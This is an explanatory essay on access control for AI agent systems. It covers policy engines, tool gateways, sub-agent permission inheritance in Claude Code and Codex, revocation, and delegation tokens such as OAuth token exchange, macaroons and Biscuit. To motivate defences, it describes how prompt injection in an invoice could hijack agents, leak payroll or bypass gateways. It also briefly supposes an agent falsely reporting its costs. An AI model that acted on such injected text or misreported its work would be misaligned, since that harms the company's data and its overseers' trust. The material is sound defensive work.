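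The security guidance for Cedar warns developers about skipped rules and recommends checking policies against a schema, which describes the data in requests. This catches many errors before anyone uses the policy, but it does not stop the mailer from labelling the payroll file "summary". AWS distinguishes facts in a signed token, which the model can't alter, from arguments that the model writes. A rule can safely test a recipient or an amount supplied by the model, because the tool acts on that value. A label only describes the file, so the enforcement point should get it from the system that stores the file.

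### In the network, at a gateway or in the service

Istio enforces rules in the network, using an Envoy proxy beside each program. The receiving program's proxy checks requests before they reach the program. A rule can name the caller's workload identity, the method and the path, and developers don't need to change the program. But according to Istio's *Security*, a program with no authorization policy accepts every request. Istio denies unmatched requests by default only when the program has at least one ALLOW policy, so administrators often begin with one that matches nothing. Rules about identity also need mutual TLS. Istio's proxies accept unencrypted traffic as well unless an administrator sets them to strict mode, which Istio strongly recommends for such rules.

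A network proxy can let the mailer reach the mail server, but Istio's rules don't cover the recipient in the request body. The proxy and the program may also interpret the same request differently. In Istio's example, a rule rejects the path `/data/secret`. A request for `/data//secret` doesn't match the rule, so the proxy lets it through. A program that treats two slashes as one then returns the secret. Istio can merge the slashes before checking the rule, but doesn't by default. If the rule had instead allowed only `/public`, the proxy would have refused the request.

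An `Allow` rule can have the same problem if its pattern is loose. In Ana's policy, `*@example.org` also matches `thief@elsewhere.com, ana@example.org`. If the mail server splits this at the comma, an outsider gets a copy. A list of exact addresses would be safer.

A tool gateway is a better place for rules about tool-call arguments, because it receives both the tool's name and the arguments the model supplied. In AWS's AgentCore service, a gateway sits between the agents and their tools and refuses every call by default once an administrator attaches a policy. AWS argues that checks written into each tool are robust but hard to audit when there are many tools. With a single gateway, an auditor has one set of rules to read.

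The gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it. If the reader also has a password for the invoice database, a hijacked reader can connect directly. Similarly, a program using Istio may be able to disable its own proxy and send traffic around it. Istio guarantees only that a caller can't bypass another program's proxy. The company should therefore keep tool credentials away from the agents and block other network routes. Zou and colleagues explicitly assume that no such routes exist and make whoever deploys the system responsible for ensuring this.

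The tool's own service can make the last check, and it has the best information about its data. If the reader requests an invoice by number, the gateway may be unable to tell whether it dates from March, but the database can. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes ZTAC, a system that works out which object a call will affect before deciding whether to allow it. ZTAC then confirms, at the moment of use, that the operation has reached that object.

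However, the invoice database has no information about activity on the mail server, and nobody can rely on a malicious tool to enforce its own restrictions. AgentKernel proposes that the operating system restrict the files and network addresses available to a tool and any further processes it starts. The mechanism works on Linux but has limited support on macOS and Windows. Ana's company could sensibly combine common rules at the gateway, rules about particular invoices in the database, and network rules that stop agents from bypassing either.

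### Tool lists and checks on each call

The simplest restriction is a list of the tools that each agent may call. AWS's gateway can derive this list from the policy. When an agent requests the available tools, the gateway leaves out those that the policy would always refuse. A shorter list prevents many accidental calls, but the gateway must still check each call, as AWS's does, because injected text could supply the name of an unlisted tool, or the model could guess it. AWS therefore overstates the benefit when it says that leaving tools out removes a whole class of risk because a model can't try to call a tool that it doesn't know exists.

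Zhou and Zhang also distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions it has authority to take. Ana's mailer uses the same mail tool for good and bad messages, so a list of allowed tools can't separate them. A check on each call can at least test the recipient against a rule.

The survey cites ToolFence as an example of a stricter check, which also examines where a sensitive argument came from and whether the agent has stayed within a budget. For Ana, such a rule could require the recipient's address to come from her request, not from an invoice. This would prevent hidden text in a supplier's invoice from being used to set the recipient, even if the address belonged to a real colleague. But someone has to specify the acceptable sources for each tool's arguments.

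### What a working policy still lets through

AWS's Cedar Analysis tool translates rules into mathematical formulas and looks for mistakes, such as a rule that is too broad. It can flag a rule that allows a discount when an order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one AWS example, the old rules refused bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Someone then limited that refusal to orders of more than 200 items. The new rules allow a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old rules would have refused, even though the added condition looks stricter.

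This is valuable because nobody complains when a rule becomes too permissive. But the analysis has no information about what Ana is trying to do. The pattern that lets her mailer send to anyone at `example.org` contains no logical error, even though her task requires only one recipient.

An action can also cause harm when a suitable rule allows it. The mailer could send a summary containing an attacker's bank details even though the sender, action and recipient are all correct. Zou and colleagues treat a poor decision that complies with policy as a reliability problem, outside their security guarantees. This is reasonable for their design, but Ana's company could lose as much money as it would from a policy violation.

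Actions that are each permitted may also do harm together, as when one call reads payroll and a later one emails it outside the company. AWS's gateway evaluates each rule using only the current request, its context and the facts in the caller's token. The earlier payroll read can therefore affect the decision on the email only if the enforcement point records the read and adds it to the context.

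Some systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey do keep such a history. SEAgent looks for patterns in a graph of interactions between agents, and VIGIL checks the order of events and how values move between calls. Bounded Agents also has a formal result about forbidden combinations. All of these depend on the monitor observing the relevant events. If the reader and the mailer use separate gateways that share no records, neither has the whole sequence. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting the combined effect of many calls is one of the main unsolved problems.

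Approval can also change after a check. In Zhou and Zhang's example, someone withdraws approval for a message while it waits in a queue. A check when the agent first called the mail tool would have been correct, but the mail server would have to check again before sending the message.

### AgentKernel's signed limits

Zou and colleagues object that policy engines such as OPA and Cedar "fail open" when misconfigured. Default deny protects against a missing `permit` rule but not an excessive one. If an administrator allows every agent to do everything, the engine will apply that rule. Zou and colleagues argue that the system has no independent way to detect the mistake, because the policy itself is the authority on what is allowed.

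They propose an upper limit that the policy can't exceed. The agent's developer declares the most that the agent may ever do, a registry signs the limit as part of the agent's identity, and the company operating the agent grants some of those rights. The security layer may narrow them again for the current situation. The agent's effective rights are those that appear in all three sets:

```
S_effective = S_developer ∩ S_operator ∩ S_context
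```

Suppose the developer's signed limit for the reader agent covers reading invoices and payroll, and the operator mistakenly grants the agent all five of Ana's rights. The agent still can't send mail or approve payments, because the signed limit includes neither. If the agent creates a sub-agent, the security layer also checks that the sub-agent's limit fits within the agent's own.

In this example, payroll remains exposed unless the context rules exclude it, because someone also chose the signed limit and set it too wide. A valid signature proves that the registry approved the limit and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the limit suits the job. A developer who sells a general-purpose mailer will probably include external mail in the limit because many customers need it, and the signed limit on Ana's mailer would then allow it.

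Cedar Analysis can detect some excessive policies, which also weakens the claim that nothing can. Cedar's `forbid` rules can serve as upper limits, but an administrator who can edit the policy can delete them. The advantage of AgentKernel's proposal is that changing a signed limit requires another party's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder called this separation of privilege and compared it to a safe-deposit box that needs two keys. The protection is much weaker if one team at Ana's company both declares the limits and writes the policy, because a single misunderstanding could affect both.

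AgentKernel's method of combining permissions could encourage developers to grant skills too many permissions. When an agent uses several skills (packages of instructions and code), it keeps only the permissions they all share. If one skill may only read invoices and another may only send mail, an agent that uses both can do neither, because the skills have no permission in common. A developer could fix this by giving both skills both permissions, but the invoice skill could then send mail.

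## How sub-agents inherit permissions

Ana's company probably has several policies for each agent. The security team sets rules for everyone, the finance department adds its own, and an administrator writes a few more for the reader. When these policies disagree, a combining rule determines what the reader may do. The reader also inherits rights from the orchestrator, which starts it and gives it access. These two forms of inheritance can fail separately. Even if a careful company policy limits the orchestrator, the orchestrator may still give each sub-agent everything the policy allows.

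### Combining an organisation's policies

Google Cloud arranges a customer's resources in a hierarchy, with the organisation at the top, then folders, projects and individual resources. According to Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control*, the effective allow policy for a resource is the union of its own policy and those it inherits from above. A narrower allow policy lower down therefore can't remove access granted higher up. For example, if a project's policy lets someone administer virtual machines, that person can administer every machine in the project, whatever the allow policy on each machine.

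Google Cloud's *Deny policies* describes deny rules, which block a permission regardless of the roles someone holds, because the system checks these rules before it checks any grant.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* also describes a policy that acts as an upper limit. This boundary sets the most that a user or role can do under its own policy, but grants nothing itself. In the example, a user named Shirley has a boundary that covers storage, monitoring and virtual machines. Her own policy grants only permission to create users, which falls outside the boundary, so she can do nothing. She has only the permissions that both policies allow, and an explicit denial in either one overrides a grant.

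Suppose the finance department's policy lets its agents read invoices and payroll, while a policy for the reader alone lets it read invoices and send internal mail. The result depends on the combining rule:

| Combining rule | What the reader may do |
|---|---|
| Add the grants together | Read invoices, read payroll, send internal mail |
| Add the grants, with a company-wide denial for payroll | Read invoices, send internal mail |
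| Treat the department's policy as an upper limit | Read invoices |

Only the last result matches the reader's task. The same limit would leave the mailer in Shirley's position, because the department's policy doesn't mention mail. But somebody would soon report the problem, so upper limits are the better default for agents, just as default deny is.

A limit on permissions can fail to block access that it doesn't explicitly deny. AWS calls a denial implicit when it results only from no rule allowing the request. Within one account, a grant in a resource's own policy may bypass an implicit denial. In AWS's example, a new employee called Nikhil has a boundary that doesn't mention the service storing the company's secrets, but he can still read a secret if its policy names him. A similar grant on the company's logs fails because his boundary explicitly denies access to them. Many programs get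 their AWS rights through a temporary session under a role, and the same exception applies if the resource's policy names that session. A boundary that listed only invoices would therefore not stop the reader from opening a payroll file whose own policy named the reader's session, but a boundary that explicitly denied access to payroll would.

Limiting a person's own permissions doesn't limit the permissions of the users they create. AWS describes an administrator, María, who lets a colleague, Zhang, set up new users. Zhang's own boundary gives him no access to storage, but he can create users who have it. Since he can also reset their passwords and issue their access keys, he could presumably use that access himself. AWS concludes that María is effectively trusting him with storage.

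An orchestrator that can create sub-agents is in the same position as Zhang, who can create users. María's policy blocks any new user who lacks the boundary she chose, so the operation fails if Zhang forgets to attach it. This precaution also suits agents well. A company could have the software refuse to start any sub-agent without a limit, instead of relying on a model to set one each time.

### Three ways to hand over rights

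The simplest way to give a sub-agent permissions is to copy all of the orchestrator's rights. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) calls this full delegation and equates it with classical impersonation. If the orchestrator holds Ana's five rights, the reader and mailer sub-agents also receive all five.

A second method gives the receiving agent only the rights that the orchestrator holds and the receiver's role also allows. Suppose the reader agent's role covers invoices, payroll and supplier contracts, and the orchestrator is acting with Ana's rights, which include payroll but not contracts. The reader can then read payroll for her but not contracts.

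The third method issues a fresh grant for each task, listing only what that task needs.

| Method | Reader | Mailer | Total rights held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | All five | All five | 10 |
| Intersection with the role | Read invoices, read payroll | Send internal mail, send external mail | 4 |
| Fresh grant for the task | Read invoices | Send internal mail | 2 |

All three approaches, even copying, satisfy attenuation in its usual sense because no sub-agent has more permissions than the orchestrator. *AI Identity* states the rule more strictly, requiring every handover to "narrow, never widen" the permitted actions, but finds no deployed standard for checking a chain of several handovers.

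Fresh grants are the most restrictive, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may discover which resource it needs only after seeing intermediate results. If Ana's March invoices refer to a credit note in another system, the agent reading them can't finish its task with a grant for invoices alone. Asking a person each time would be slow, and if the orchestrator's model writes the grants, a hijacked orchestrator could request excessive permissions.

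Combining a fresh grant with an upper limit solves most of that last problem. In AWS, a program can supply a session policy when it requests temporary credentials for a role. The session gets only the permissions that both the role's policy and the session policy allow, so the request can only remove rights. The orchestrator could ask for a reader session limited to invoices. If injected text led it to ask for external mail as well, the reader's role would still block that access. However, a hijacked orchestrator could leave payroll access in, since the role allows it.

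Ibrahim and Li's framework checks an agent's permissions at the time of the request instead of fixing them in a credential. An agent may use a resource only if a user with access has delegated to it, directly or through other agents; it has an active session in the right part of the organisation; and the resource falls within what the user delegated. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour and the agent has a session in the engineering department, so it can view an engineering folder that Bob can view. The access ends when the hour is up or somebody removes the session from engineering. A delegation can also carry a depth limit, which is the number of further handovers allowed in the chain. An agent with a limit of zero cannot delegate further.

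The framework still requires judgement about which permissions are narrower than others. A document inside a folder is plainly a smaller scope than the folder, but it is harder to rank "edit the proposal" against "read the budget". Ibrahim and Li leave such orderings to the people who write policies for each domain.

### Two narrow agents, one wide channel

With fresh grants, Ana's reader can't send anything and her mailer can't read any records. But the reader's summary still reaches the mailer through the orchestrator, and the mailer sends it. The task requires this path, and data from the records could leak along it.

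The size of a possible leak depends on the rights each sub-agent is granted. If the intersection method sets those rights, text hidden in an invoice could cause the collusion that Ji and colleagues describe, in which the reader puts payroll figures in its summary along with an instruction that leads the mailer to send them outside the company. If each sub-agent has only one right, they could at worst send invoice data to the wrong people inside the company, which is much less serious but could still expose a supplier's confidential prices.

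Shrinking the two lists of rights further can't close the path, because the reader still needs access to documents and the mailer still needs to send messages. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include authority to transmit it. To enforce that difference, the mailer's enforcement point would need a record of where the text in a message came from, which neither agent's list contains.

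Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a partial safeguard on this path. According to its documentation page *Create custom subagents*, sub-agents working in sequence return their results to the main agent, which passes the relevant parts to the next one. Claude Code scans each report first, neutralises text that imitates its own system messages, and adds a warning line if the report mentions certain permission settings. A header also states that instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. These measures may help against smuggled instructions, but they wouldn't stop payroll figures, which look like any other numbers. Anthropic warns that the scan does not replace restricting what a sub-agent can access.

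### What Claude Code and Codex pass on by default

As of November 2026, a sub-agent in Claude Code inherits the main agent's built-in tools and MCP tools unless its definition restricts them. Claude Code withholds a few, such as the tool for asking the user a question, and gives background sub-agents a shorter list. That list still includes tools for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages, along with every MCP tool. A "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the conversation, gets exactly the parent's tools.

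If Ana's orchestrator ran in Claude Code with connections to the invoice database and the mail server, both sub-agents would therefore receive both connections. A `tools` line in each sub-agent's definition could limit it to one connection, because the line is an allowlist that removes every tool not listed.

Anthropic's software kit for building agents has a similar-looking setting, `allowed_tools`, but *Configure permissions* explains that it only approves the listed tools in advance. A developer who allows `Read` and also selects the `bypassPermissions` mode, which skips approval prompts, has approved every tool, although deny rules still apply.

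Claude Code's permission modes determine when a person must approve an action. If the main agent is in `bypassPermissions`, in the mode that accepts file edits automatically, or in the mode where a model reviews actions, each sub-agent runs in the same mode, and Claude Code ignores any stricter mode in the sub-agent's definition. In version 2.1.267 and later, a sub-agent's definition alone can't turn on `bypassPermissions`. But when the main agent asks before every edit, a definition can still let its sub-agent edit files without asking.

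A sub-agent can also have rights that the main agent lacks, since its definition may connect it to an MCP server that the main agent can't use. This keeps a rarely needed tool out of the main conversation, and an organisation's central restrictions on servers still apply. But it recreates Zhang's situation, because a hijacked main agent can use the sub-agent to do what it can't do itself. Rights can also pass from a sub-agent to the main agent. If Ana gives a background sub-agent an approval that lasts for the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, so letting the mailer write to one outside service could give the main agent the same permission.

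Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar default. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* stated that sub-agents inherit the current sandbox policy, which restricts what their commands can do on the machine. A custom agent's file can set a stricter sandbox, such as read-only, and any connection settings it omits come from the parent. However, when Codex starts a sub-agent, it reapplies the choices the user has made during the session, even if the agent's file has different defaults. These choices include `--yolo`, which turns off both approvals and the sandbox. A review agent defined as read-only could therefore start with full access because the user had loosened the parent's settings earlier.

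Codex applies default deny when nobody is available to approve an action, so the action fails and the parent agent receives the error. Codex also lets the main agent create sub-agents but stops those from creating more, whereas Claude Code allows three layers. OpenAI justifies its limit by cost and predictability, but the limit also shortens the delegation chain. Claude Code's limit is adjustable, and a company can switch nesting off. Switching it off may be wise where sub-agents have different permissions, because Claude Code ignores any list in a sub-agent's definition that restricts which types of agent it may start.

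Copying the parent agent's permissions to its sub-agents is a poor choice for Ana's company, where the parent may have rights to payroll and payments. It is understandable in tools that one programmer runs on one computer, where missing permissions are a constant nuisance.

### Taking rights back

Suppose the company withdraws the reader's access halfway through a job. The reader may still hold a token that is valid until it expires, and an enforcement point may have stored its last decision. A sub-agent that the reader started may have a token that expires after the reader's. Zhou and Zhang add that a delegated agent can keep working after the parent has changed its plan.

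Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a simple formula for budgeting the number of operations that may still go through on withdrawn authority:

```
stale operations = v × (TTL + δ)
```

Here `v` is the rate of operations, `TTL` is the credential's lifetime, and `δ` is the time news of the withdrawal takes to arrive. An agent that makes ten calls a second, with a five-minute token and a five-second delay, could make 3,050 calls. Shortening the token's lifetime to 30 seconds would cut this to 350.

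Existing systems don't determine who else should lose access when one delegation is withdrawn from a chain that crosses several organisations. An OAuth server revokes the tokens it issued, and a SPIFFE trust domain manages credentials within its own boundaries.

When a company withdraws a delegation, cutting off the receiving agent and everything below it works if every agent has one parent, but agents are often shared. Suppose Ana's orchestrator and a colleague's orchestrator both use the mailer, which in turn uses a translation agent run by an outside vendor. If the company withdraws only the link from Ana's orchestrator, cutting off everything below that link would stop the mailer and the translator, although the colleague's delegation is still valid. If Ana's orchestrator were the mailer's only user, the mailer and the translator should both stop, but a company that searched only its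 own records would miss the translator.

VERA revokes single links. Its rule is that an agent keeps its authority as long as one valid path connects it to a trusted starting point, such as Ana. Let `G` be the graph of all delegations, `e` the withdrawn link, and `reach` the set of agents that such paths connect. The agents that should lose authority are then

```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})
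```

which means everyone reachable before the withdrawal but not after it. Equivalently, these are the agents for whom every path ran through the withdrawn link. A computer can find them by searching the graph twice, once with the link and once without.

When a company withdraws several delegations at once, its software must calculate their combined effect. If the company cancels both orchestrators' links to the mailer and the software checks each cancellation against the original graph, it finds no agents to cut off either time, because the other link is still in that graph. The software must remove both links before searching, or update the graph after each removal. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs and found that adding up separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Their samples all targeted agents with several parents, so the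 rate elsewhere would be lower, but a company would cancel several delegations together in an emergency.

The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and 13 of them contained an agent with more than one parent. Across 1,960 simulated withdrawals, cutting off everything below the link gave the right answer 35.7% of the time, and searching only one organisation's records did so 49.0% of the time. VERA was right every time, as expected, because its own definition set the right answer. The useful finding is that the simpler rules do badly once agents are shared. The researchers used their own workflows, so the figures don't measure how common sharing is in practice.

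VERA attaches signed evidence to each revocation so that the vendor receiving it can verify it. The evidence includes a surviving path for each agent that keeps its authority and a complete list of incoming links for each agent that loses it. The agent's own organisation signs that list, so the sender can't hide a valid delegation by leaving it out. The check took about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents, and it runs once per revocation rather than on every tool call.

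If an attacker has taken over a shared agent such as the mailer, the company should revoke the agent itself, however many valid delegations it has. Liu and colleagues accept this for stolen keys. Their rule also doesn't fit work that needs two approvals, or authority that depends on the delegation path. If Ana's orchestrator let the mailer send external mail and her colleague's let it send only internal mail, the mailer should stay active after losing Ana's link but no longer be able to send external mail.

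VERA also relies on other systems to deliver revocations. It determines which agents should lose authority, but a tool server will keep accepting their calls until it receives the revocation. Ibrahim and Li avoid much of this delay by checking the current delegations at each request, which requires a central service that every agent can reach. Neither approach can take back information that an agent has already shared. If the reader has passed its summary to the mailer, the mailer will still have the summary after the reader loses access to invoices.

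## Tokens that carry delegated rights

Ana's company may decide that the reader needs only the right to read invoices, but the invoice database needs evidence of that decision when the reader calls. An SVID doesn't provide that evidence, because it contains only the reader's name. The usual solution is a second credential, a signed token that identifies whose rights the caller is using and which of those rights it may use.

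### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, IETF RFC 8693) describes how a program can trade one token for another that suits its next call. The exchange can result in either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the reader gets a token in Ana's name, and the invoice database can't distinguish the reader from Ana. With delegation, the token names both Ana, whose rights are in use, and the reader, which is acting for her.

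In the standard, "impersonation" refers only to whose name is on the token. Ibrahim and Li equate it with copying all of a user's rights, but an impersonation token may cover only invoices and last a minute, and a delegation token may carry all five of Ana's rights. Delegation is still the better choice for agents because the database's log can then show that the reader agent, not Ana, opened February's invoices.

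### Exchanging one token for another

Suppose the reader has received a token from the orchestrator and needs one for the invoice database. It sends a request like this to the company's authorization server, the program that issues tokens:

```
grant_type         : urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      : (the token from the orchestrator)
subject_token_type : urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
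actor_token        : (the reader's JWT-SVID)
actor_token_type   : urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience           : invoice-database
scope              : invoices.read
```

The subject token represents Ana, and the actor token represents the reader. The audience is the service that should accept the new token, and the scope lists the rights that the new token should carry. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy, and returns a new token or an error. Only the first three fields are required in every request. According to the standard's worked example, a request without an actor token can result only in impersonation.

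A token request should normally name only one service, because every listed scope applies to every listed service. If an agent needs to read the invoice database and send mail, and it lists both services with `read` and `send` in one request, it also requests permission to read mail.

The reader should also have to prove its own identity to the server, and can use an SVID to do so if the server supports it. The standard lets a company skip this check, but warns that anyone who stole a token could then exchange it for others.

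### Ana's request, token by token

Ana's request could use five tokens. All of them have `ana@example.org` in the `sub` (subject) claim, a claim being one labelled statement inside a token. The other claims change from call to call:

| Call | `aud` | `scope` | `act` | `may_act` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's browser to orchestrator | Orchestrator | All five rights | None | Orchestrator |
| Orchestrator to reader | Reader | `invoices.read` | Orchestrator | Reader |
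| Reader to invoice database | Invoice database | `invoices.read` | Reader, then orchestrator | None |
| Orchestrator to mailer | Mailer | `mail.internal` | Orchestrator | Mailer |
| Mailer to mail server | Mail server | `mail.internal` | Mailer, then orchestrator | None |

The token that the reader presents to the database would look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.org",
  "sub": "ana@example.org",
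  "aud": "invoice-database",
  "exp": 1775034300,
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.org/finance/invoice-reader",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://example.org/finance/orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

The `iss` claim names the server that issued the token, `aud` names its audience, and `exp` gives the time it expires. The outermost name in the `act` (actor) claim is the current actor, and each earlier actor is nested one level deeper.

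The `may_act` claim helps the authorization server decide who may perform the next exchange. The orchestrator's token for the reader names the reader in this claim, so if the mailer stole the token and tried to exchange it, a server that checked the claim would refuse. The claim contains only an identity, so it can't limit which rights the reader may request or for how long.

### Recording a chain does not narrow it

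The `act` claim would be the same even if the reader's token carried all five of Ana's rights. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but the standard doesn't require a new token to be narrower than the old one. In one of its examples, a client exchanges a token that has the scopes `orders`, `profile` and `history` for one that has the same scopes and expires about 50 minutes later.

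Any narrowing therefore depends on the authorization server's policy. Ana's company should configure the server to refuse scopes that the subject token lacks, because otherwise a hijacked reader could ask for `payroll.read` and might get it. The server should also make the new token expire no later than the old one. An exchange leaves the original token valid, so the orchestrator still holds a token for all five rights after obtaining narrower ones. Cancelling the original doesn't automatically cancel the tokens that came from it.

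Under the standard, a service must base its decision on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only, so it can't use the recorded chain to fill this gap. If the company bars the orchestrator from payroll but allows the reader in, the payroll service must not refuse a request on the grounds that the orchestrator appears earlier in the chain. The authorization server has to apply that restriction when it sets the token's scope.

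In his paper on AIP, Prakash makes a different criticism, wrongly claiming that token exchange produces a new token with no record of the original chain. Nested `act` claims can provide that record, but the server can leave them out, and only the server signs them. If the server omits the orchestrator, the database cannot detect the omission.

Two individual drafts submitted to the IETF aim to make these records more dependable. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending and checking a chain over successive exchanges, and defines six ways to do so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent actors across kinds of OAuth token.

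### Binding a token to its holder

Unless the company adds further protection, the tokens in Ana's chain are bearer tokens, so a thief can replay them. RFC 8693 leaves protection against replay to other specifications, two of which are in common use.

The first uses mutual TLS. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the reader's certificate in the token, and the database compares it with the certificate on the current connection. A thief who has the token but not the certificate's private key fails the comparison. With SPIFFE, the certificate can be an X.509-SVID, but the token stops working when SPIRE replaces the certificate, and the reader has to get a new token.

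The other method, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), puts the fingerprint of a separate public key in the token. For each request, the reader signs a short statement containing the HTTP method, the URL, the time and a unique number. DPoP still works when a proxy decrypts the traffic, whereas comparing certificates usually doesn't. But the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so a malicious proxy could change the recipient of a message.

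Binding also helps limit delegated rights. If the orchestrator's token works only with the orchestrator's key, the orchestrator can't simply pass it to the reader. The reader has to get its own token, and the authorization server can narrow the rights when it issues that token. Like an SVID, though, a bound token doesn't stop prompt injection.

Another option is to keep tokens away from agents. *AI Identity* describes vaults that store credentials and give an agent only a reference. The vault makes the call itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. An attacker can't use a copied reference as a credential, but a hijacked agent can presumably still ask the vault to make a harmful call.

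### Macaroons

With token exchange, only the authorization server can narrow a token's rights. This is inconvenient when an orchestrator creates many short-lived sub-agents, and difficult when the sub-agents belong to organisations that use other servers. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from an HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short value that nobody can compute without the key. Suppose the invoice database has a secret key `K` and issues a macaroon to the orchestrator, which restricts it twice before giving it to the reader:

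```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "operation == read")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "month == 2026-03")
```

Each value is the key for the next step. The orchestrator receives `s0`, so it can calculate `s1` and `s2`, but it gives the reader only the identifier, the two caveats and `s2`. The reader can add a third caveat by using `s2` as a key. To remove the restriction to March, the reader would need `s1`, which it can't calculate from `s2`. The database has `K`, so it can repeat the calculation, compare the result with the signature, and then check that the request meets every caveat.

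A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the payment system could issue a macaroon that works only with fresh proof from an approval service that Ana has approved the payment. A hijacked agent could request her approval but couldn't forge the proof.

Macaroon caveats can express time limits and restrictions on a tool's arguments, although Prakash argues that they are too simple for either. Birgisson and colleagues expect both to be common, and their examples include an expiry time and a limit to one block of stored data. The difficulty is that caveats have no standard language. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) describes a caveat as basically an array of bytes, so each developer must design a way to write and test conditions. Madden's slides on macaroons (2024) show that caveats can reuse OAuth's claims for scope, audience,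 expiry and key binding, but also list the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

Macaroons are bearer credentials, and only a service with the secret key can verify them. Prakash objects that every verifier could therefore forge them. This adds no risk when the invoice database checks its own macaroons, because the database already controls the invoices. But if the company also lets its tool gateway check them, an attacker who took over the gateway could create unrestricted macaroons for the database.

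### Biscuit

Biscuit is a token format that also lets the holder add restrictions, but it uses public-key signatures instead of a shared secret. A company signs the first block of the token with its private key, and any service with the matching public key can verify the token without being able to create one. This suits Ana's company if an outside vendor runs the mailer, because the vendor's mail server can check tokens without holding any of the company's secrets.

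The first block also includes a new public key, and the token carries the matching private key. To restrict the token, the orchestrator writes another block and signs it with that private key. It adds a new key pair for the next holder and removes the old private key before passing the token on. The reader can't replace the orchestrator's block because it doesn't have the key that signed it.

Biscuit expresses rights and restrictions in a version of Datalog, a small logic language. A token for the reader could contain these two blocks:

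```
// Block 0, signed by the company
right("invoices", "read");
right("payroll", "read");

// Block 1, added by the orchestrator
check if operation("invoices", "read");
check if month("2026-03");
check if time($t), $t < 2026-04-01T09:05:00Z;
```

When the reader makes a request, the database supplies facts about it, such as the operation, the invoice's month and the current time, and every check must succeed. A hijacked reader could add a block containing `right("payroll", "read")`, but by default a service ignores facts from later blocks when it decides what the company granted. *Auth Biscuit*, the library documentation on Hackage, has a similar example in which a holder limits a token to requests from the same computer.

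Biscuit and macaroons let a holder narrow a token's rights but don't require it. A hijacked or careless orchestrator can pass on its token unchanged, which gives the agent that receives it every right the orchestrator had. The holder can seal a Biscuit so that nobody can add blocks, but anyone who has it can still forward it. Since the authorization server takes no part in the handover, it can't refuse a grant that is too broad. A company that uses these tokens therefore still needs to limit each agent's rights by role at the enforcement point.

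### AIP's chain of signed blocks

Prakash's AIP uses Biscuit for delegation chains and adds rules for agents. The person or system that starts the job signs an authority block with the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum delegation depth (three by default). Each agent that delegates appends a block with its own name, the receiver's name, narrower rights and a reason for the delegation. Because each agent signs with its own key, the chain, unlike nested `act` claims, doesn't depend on one server's record of the delegations.

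In Prakash's example, an orchestrator can use any tool and has a budget of $5.00. It gives a research agent the search and browsing tools and a budget of $0.50. The research agent then creates a temporary agent that can only search and can spend up to $0.10. The temporary agent adds a completion block that records a fingerprint of its result and a cost of $0.03. By default, nobody else confirms that block, so a dishonest agent could report a false cost.

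Each delegation adds roughly 340 to 380 bytes to the token. In the Python version, a token grew from 444 bytes with no delegations to 2,196 bytes with five, well under the 8-kilobyte limit that Prakash gives for HTTP headers. Verification took less than a millisecond, even with five delegations. Size and speed are therefore not serious objections to carrying the whole chain with each request.

The spending limits don't cap total spending, because each applies to one token and the verifier keeps no running total. The orchestrator with $5.00 could give 20 agents $0.50 each, $10.00 in total, and every token would pass. Prakash leaves the total to the software that runs the agents. The required reason also offers little protection against a hijacked agent, since any non-empty text satisfies the rule.

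A stolen AIP token also works until it expires, unless the connection provides further protection. The first version of AIP relies on token lifetimes of less than an hour instead of a full revocation system.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises AIP for trusting a single issuer at the start of the chain, because an attacker who took over that issuer could create a token with every right. It proposes separate signatures from the agent's developer and its operator, as in AgentKernel. The criticism is fair, but InterSAGE is an untested design with no implementation. It also relies on a central registry, and the paper acknowledges that a compromise of that registry would be catastrophic.

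### AgentCap's check from leaf to root

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, take a stricter approach to what an agent may hand over. Their policy engine issues a token for one action on one resource, with a limited number of calls. An agent may delegate the token to another agent in the same session if these conditions hold, where the marked letters describe the new token:

```
a' = a     (same action)
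r' = r     (same resource)
b' ≤ b     (no more calls)
e' ≤ e     (no later expiry)
d' < d     (fewer further handovers)
```

If the orchestrator holds a token for ten reads of the invoice database and two further handovers, it can give the reader agent a token for five reads and one handover. The reader agent can then delegate one last time. These conditions compare each token only with its parent, so by themselves they don't limit the total number of calls the orchestrator's sub-agents may make.

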